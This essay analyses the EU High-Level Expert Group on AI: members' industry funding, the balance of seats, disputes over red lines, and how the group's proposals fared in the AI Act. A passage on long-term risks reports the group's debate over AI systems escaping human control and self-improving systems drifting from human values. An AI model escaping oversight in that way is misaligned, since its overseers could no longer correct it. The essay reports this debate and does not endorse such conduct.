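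Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, which covered his time in the group's main phase of work. He was also a senior research fellow at CEPS, whose corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each paying €15,000 a year. All three took part in a CEPS task force on AI that he chaired. The group's list of members gave both his employers but not the name of his Google chair.

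Renda replied that he had been an independent member and that neither post had interfered with his work in the group. He said he had applied successfully for the chair and that Google had taken no part in the selection or in his activities afterwards.

The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, views CEPS less favorably. Google began funding the think tank in 2014, during the Commission's antitrust investigation of the company, and CEPS researchers then published papers opposing the Commission's investigations. The project also cites Renda's remarks at a European Parliament forum on internet monopolies in January 2015. The timing looks bad for CEPS, but it does not show that the funding changed anyone's views, and Renda may already have held his.

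Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that this would still be a problem. He argued that industry money can influence policy without changing what anyone thinks. Academics who are critical of Big Tech are less likely to apply for posts it pays for, so those friendlier to the industry get more posts and more say in policy. This is a stronger argument than an accusation of bribery, and assurances of independence do not answer it, because the selection of experts could be skewed even if Floridi and Renda were both entirely sincere. Showing that this happened in the AI HLEG would require comparing its members with the applicants DG CNECT rejected.

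The civil society organisation Access Now also takes money from technology companies, though it criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for regulation and red lines. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst there, told EUobserver that the organisation was "massively critical" when it had reason to be, but was not "an anti-tech lobby". Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said it did not tie its contributions to particular positions or research results. Google and Microsoft did not reply to EUobserver.

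Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who has refused Google funding, said that AI researchers find it nearly impossible to avoid industry money. If so, DG CNECT could hardly have filled the academic seats with people who had no ties, but it could have made their ties public. Instead, the Commission refused to give EUobserver the members' declarations of interests, saying they contained personal data.

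Three months before the article, Breton assured the Parliament that officials scrutinised the declarations, but nobody outside the Commission can tell how strict those officials were without seeing the documents. Even publishing them would give an incomplete picture, because only members appointed in a personal capacity had to file a declaration.

### What a fair share would be

The AI HLEG can be compared with later EU bodies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires its advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small firms and other companies. The AI HLEG would roughly have met the first requirement, with 24 members on the industry side and 27 others, but it had too few small firms to meet the second. The Act's scientific panel is stricter, since its experts must be independent of AI providers, which would exclude employees of Google,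 IBM or SAP. The AI HLEG looks more balanced than JTC 21, the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) put corporate interests at 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) put civil society's share at 9 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the AI HLEG in April 2019.

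The standards committee is an undemanding comparison, since companies have traditionally written technical standards. The advisory forum is a closer match because it also brings stakeholders together to advise the Commission. Compared with the forum, industry's overall share of the group was defensible. The problem was the other half, where academics held 17 seats and civil society only seven. A fairer group could have kept a similar number of companies for the Ethics Guidelines, but it would have needed more consumer bodies, unions and rights organisations, especially when it began advising on regulation.

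More seats for other groups would not have guaranteed them as much influence as industry. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and let about 1,000 participants comment. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, still complained that technology companies had "structural advantages". The companies that build the models could attend dedicated workshops with the working group chairs.

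## Whether the composition changed what the group wrote

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and rapporteur for the Ethics Guidelines, says industry members forced the group to drop its red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He calls the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent binding law. Even so, he told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines were "the best and most substantial document we have on the planet" on the subject.

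Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator at the Commission, argues that no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others, because the group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Every member signed, and nobody used the right to write a dissenting opinion. She adds that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide according to whether members came from companies, academia or civil society.

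The signatures are weak evidence of agreement. A notice on the first page of the guidelines warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, and Metzinger himself signed. Smuha's point about the divisions is stronger, but her two examples are long-term risks and the principle of "beneficence" (that AI should do good), and she does not mention red lines.

Consensus stops a majority from outvoting a minority, but it also makes a threat to leave more powerful, which Smuha does not mention. If several members walk out, the text is no longer a consensus text. Members made such threats at least twice, according to press reports. No transcripts of the meetings are public, as Palladino notes in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, so much of what follows depends on what members later told journalists.

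### Red lines

Metzinger says that he and Urs Bergmann of Zalando initially had the job of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and proposed ruling out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

EUobserver reports that, after several meetings, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

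Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC supports part of this account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Two named members say that industry opposed the term, but Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum and probably for the chair's instruction. Neither article names the companies that threatened to leave or includes a reply from Ala-Pietilä.

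When the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, the section on disputed uses already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The heading was therefore changed before the public consultation began, possibly because industry had won the argument over it. The members admitted in the draft that they had not agreed how far the listed uses were a concern, and asked the public for its views.

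All four of the uses that Metzinger mentions were in that section, in milder terms than a red line:

- On identification, the draft treats consent as absent by default but accepts that identifying people can be right, for example to detect fraud or terrorist financing.
- On scoring, it warns that large-scale judgements of people's morality by public authorities endanger their freedom. For narrower kinds of scoring, it asks for transparency and ideally a way to opt out.
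- On hidden AI, it says that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine.
- On weapons, it supports the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position, but also suggests that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage.

The draft is blunter in its list of fundamental rights, which says that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This is effectively a red line, so the draft still contained at least one absolute rule despite the objection to that term.

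Metzinger went too far when he complained that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document", meaning the final version. Smuha quotes a passage from the final guidelines that calls certain rights, such as human dignity, absolute and says they cannot be balanced against anything else. The guidelines also state that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an AI system "should not proceed in that form". But Metzinger has a point about specific uses of AI, because developers must work out for themselves which systems fail that test, whereas a list of red lines would have ruled some out in advance.

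Klöver and Fanta also present the final text's language of "tensions" as a replacement for the red lines. Smuha attributes at least some of that language to the consultation, where respondents wanted to know what to do when two ethical principles conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs in response.

If Metzinger's account of the ultimatum is right, industry changed the text, but it is less clear that its number of seats made the difference. Because the guidelines were voluntary and the Commission wanted companies to follow them, a threat to leave from five large companies could have done almost as much damage as one from 15. A smaller industry contingent would have had fewer people to attend meetings, draft and comment, but it could still have made this threat. The consumer and union representatives could have threatened to leave too, though neither article reports that they did.

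### Long-term risks

The dispute over long-term risks does not fit well with the idea that industry dominated the group, because academics were on both sides. Metzinger and others wanted the guidelines to cover the possibility that AI systems will one day escape human control, become conscious or develop their own morality. Metzinger conceded that this was very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta do not name a source for the threat or quote Dignum or Floridi about it.

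The December draft gave the subject its own subsection, which the members called "highly controversial". The three possibilities it named were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them) and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The draft argued that the probability might be very low but the harm could be very high, so it was worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

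The group went further in the draft's footnotes. In one, it warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and need rights of their own. In another, it explained that a self-improving system could lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because its goals might change as it rewrote itself.

The consultation did not settle the matter, because respondents were as divided as the group. Smuha writes that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether these particular possibilities counted as risks at all. In the final text, the examples appear only in a footnote, which says that some members take them seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic".

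By late 2026, many AI researchers took the loss of human control over AI seriously as a risk.

Floridi's research had funding from Google, but that is a weak explanation for his position, since nothing in the reports suggests that Google asked for the change. The broadest counts put Jaan Tallinn on the industry side as an investor, but he had co-founded a research centre on this kind of risk. Although what he said in the meetings is not on public record, his background shows that a member's sector is a poor guide to their opinion on this subject, which supports Smuha's claim about the dividing lines.

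### Google's proposal and other borrowed text

Jakob Uszkoreit, the member from Google, proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text, according to EUobserver's sources. The group refused. Thiébaut Weber of the trade union confederation ETUC recalled the answer as "sorry – but no". Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien said the wording itself was unobjectionable but members were angry about Google's conduct. Uszkoreit did not reply to EUobserver.

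Two named witnesses describe this episode, so it is better attested than the ultimatum. In one of its first meetings, the group also argued heatedly about whether to write its texts in Google Docs, and chose another system. Google, one of the best-known companies in the group, could not get its wording or even its software accepted. But others could easily refuse its request, because adding a paragraph to a consensus text requires nearly everyone's agreement, whereas a determined minority is enough to keep a word out.

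The group's December draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had condensed dozens of earlier principles into beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Four of the group's members co-wrote the project's 2018 paper: the academics Floridi, Dignum and Raja Chatila, and Francesca Rossi, who worked for IBM.

The final guidelines of April 2019 dropped beneficence but kept the other four principles under slightly different names. A few academics with a ready-made framework therefore had far more visible influence on the basic structure of the text than Google did. Smuha does not say who wanted to drop beneficence, only that members from the same sector disagreed about it.

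### The Policy Recommendations

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had clashed over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the group's proposals on regulation. Consumers and the technology industry therefore had one drafter each, a more even split than in the group's seats overall. In April 2019 Pachl expected the work to be difficult. Klöver and Fanta reported that the preliminary talks had already become heated, and DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws.

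The drafters also had little time. The group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Ethics Guidelines, and the Commission wanted the recommendations by June. The delay may have suited DIGITALEUROPE and its members, as Klöver and Fanta write, but they attribute it to the Commission's tight schedule and do not report that industry asked for it.

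The text published on 26 June 2019 was firmer than this start suggested. Smuha writes that the group called for exploring binding rules to address the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. It wanted the EU to consider three legal duties for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives: making their decisions traceable, opening them to audit, and submitting them to oversight before use.

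*Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, the organisation that three of the members founded, lists a ban on mass scoring of individuals and restrictions on the development of automated lethal weapons. It also includes an instruction to "define red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders. The phrase "red lines" had disappeared from the guidelines less than three months earlier, when the group had much the same members.

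The different readership may explain this, because the recommendations were addressed to governments and EU institutions, not companies. A company that sold no citizen-scoring systems could accept a ban on citizen scoring without changing any product. It could also accept a promise to define red lines later, in a process it would take part in. So the return of the phrase does not disprove Metzinger's account of the earlier dispute.

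Pachl told EUobserver that the advice on regulation had come out "rather watered-down". As the joint drafter, she was well placed to know what had been lost, but the article does not identify the proposals she meant, and no earlier version is public for comparison.

Some of the group's wording supports her. The group warned that a pervasive AI surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", as quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). The last five words weaken the warning because they leave open how much surveillance is acceptable. *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance say experts*, an article on Access Now's website, counts the proposals on scoring and surveillance among the report's relatively few concrete ones.

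Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had a seat in the group and criticised its recommendations on the day they appeared. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, it welcomed the scoring ban, the call for tighter limits on biometrics and the plan for red-line criteria. Its main complaint was that the recommendations aimed above all to maximise the use of AI in companies and public services. Fanny Hidvegi, its representative in the group, wanted safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead. Access Now was criticising the text's priorities, and a member could lose on those while winning several individual proposals. It was also partly criticising the mandate, since the Commission had asked for advice on investment.

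### Ethics washing

Metzinger accused both companies and governments of ethics washing. He argued that long ethical debates postpone laws that would disrupt a company's business, and that politicians too sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation.

Some commenters on the December draft thought that it confused ethics with law and could encourage ethics washing. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text. The draft had combined respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles in a single component of trustworthy AI. The final version separates them, so that a system has to be lawful as well as ethical and robust. It also repeats the draft's disclaimer that the guidelines do not replace regulation or aim to deter it.

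Smuha argues that critics should not blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for exactly that. This is a fair defence of the members, but it does not answer Metzinger's charge against politicians, since the Commission chose to start with ethics. Her better evidence is that the same group went on to recommend considering binding rules, and that Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president.

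The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the ethics work did not prevent a law, though it may have delayed one by taking up the group's time. Critics would need evidence of the companies' plans to show that they intended any delay, and the only such evidence in Metzinger's interviews is his account of how the companies behaved in meetings.

Companies' responses to the guidelines are also ambiguous. According to Palladino, AXA, IBM and SAP, which all had people in the group, endorsed or cited the guidelines in their own policies. In 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Palladino treats this as a sign that a shared commitment to rights might influence companies, but notes that IBM did not explain what it would change. The announcement also followed the killing of George Floyd in the United States, which is a more obvious cause than the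 EU guidelines.

### Studies of the group's work

Palladino, a political scientist at the University of Salerno, examined whether the members formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy goal. Palladino first used members' biographies and CVs to map which organisations they shared. Twenty-nine members belonged to one connected network, much of it academic and technical. Seven more, all from private firms, formed a separate one. The remaining 16 shared no organisation with anyone else in the group, and civil society bodies were most concentrated among them.

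Seat counts don't show that many academics and some business members already had ties to the same institutions and had worked on the same statements of AI principles. Civil society members were more likely to arrive without such connections, which may have made it harder for them to find allies. But Palladino measured shared affiliations, not friendships or votes, so this effect is only plausible.

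The second part of the study compared what members believed. Palladino collected their articles, blog posts and public statements, preferably from before the group existed, and coded the ideas in them by hand. Usable texts were available for 40 of the 52 members. These are five of the ideas that members shared widely:

| Idea | Members out of 40 |
|---|---|
| AI has both potential and risks | 28 |
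| AI should be human-centric | 25 |
| Designers should build values into AI systems | 24 |
| Human or fundamental rights | 22 |
| AI should be lawful | 17 |

Palladino concludes that the members shared a strong commitment to fundamental rights, which the guidelines then reflected, and that they were divided only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society and the more politically engaged members wanted dedicated legislation. Even on regulation, Palladino found the positions closer than in earlier debates about technology.

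The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the figures support. Fundamental rights came up in the texts of 22 members, just over half of those studied, and some of the texts were position papers by a member's organisation. Companies also have good reasons to praise human rights in public, whatever they argue for in private. Still, the study makes it unlikely that industry members joined the group opposed to the whole idea of rights-based AI. The disagreement it found was over regulation, and the drafting disputes suggest that companies pushed hardest on that issue.

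In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, is much more critical of the group's second text. He finds serious shortcomings in how the group framed problems and handled representation and expertise. He also argues that it failed to acknowledge who holds power over the infrastructure of the digital economy. If he is right, comparing drafts will understate the effect of the group's composition, because subjects that nobody raised won't appear in any draft.

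### The disputed uses in the AI Act

The AI Act now bans some of what Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out, but not all of it.

| Proposed red line | Policy Recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Ban mass scoring of individuals | Bans social scoring that leads to unfair treatment |
| Facial recognition | Avoid unjustified biometric identification and tracking | Bans scraping to build face databases; bans live police use in public, with exceptions |
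| Hidden AI | Require AI systems to disclose that they are not human | Requires disclosure in most cases |
| Autonomous weapons | Monitor and restrict their development | Does not cover military systems |

The recommendations in the table come from ALLAI's summary and, for disclosure, from Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI*. The Act's prohibitions include social scoring, scraping face images, harmful manipulation and some predictions of who will commit a crime (Council of Europe, 2025).

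Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the scoring ban still allows lenders to assess creditworthiness and insurers to score risk, as long as they have a clearly defined and lawful purpose.

According to EUobserver, the Commission used only five of the seven requirements from the group's Ethics Guidelines in its 2021 legislative proposal. It considered environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act".
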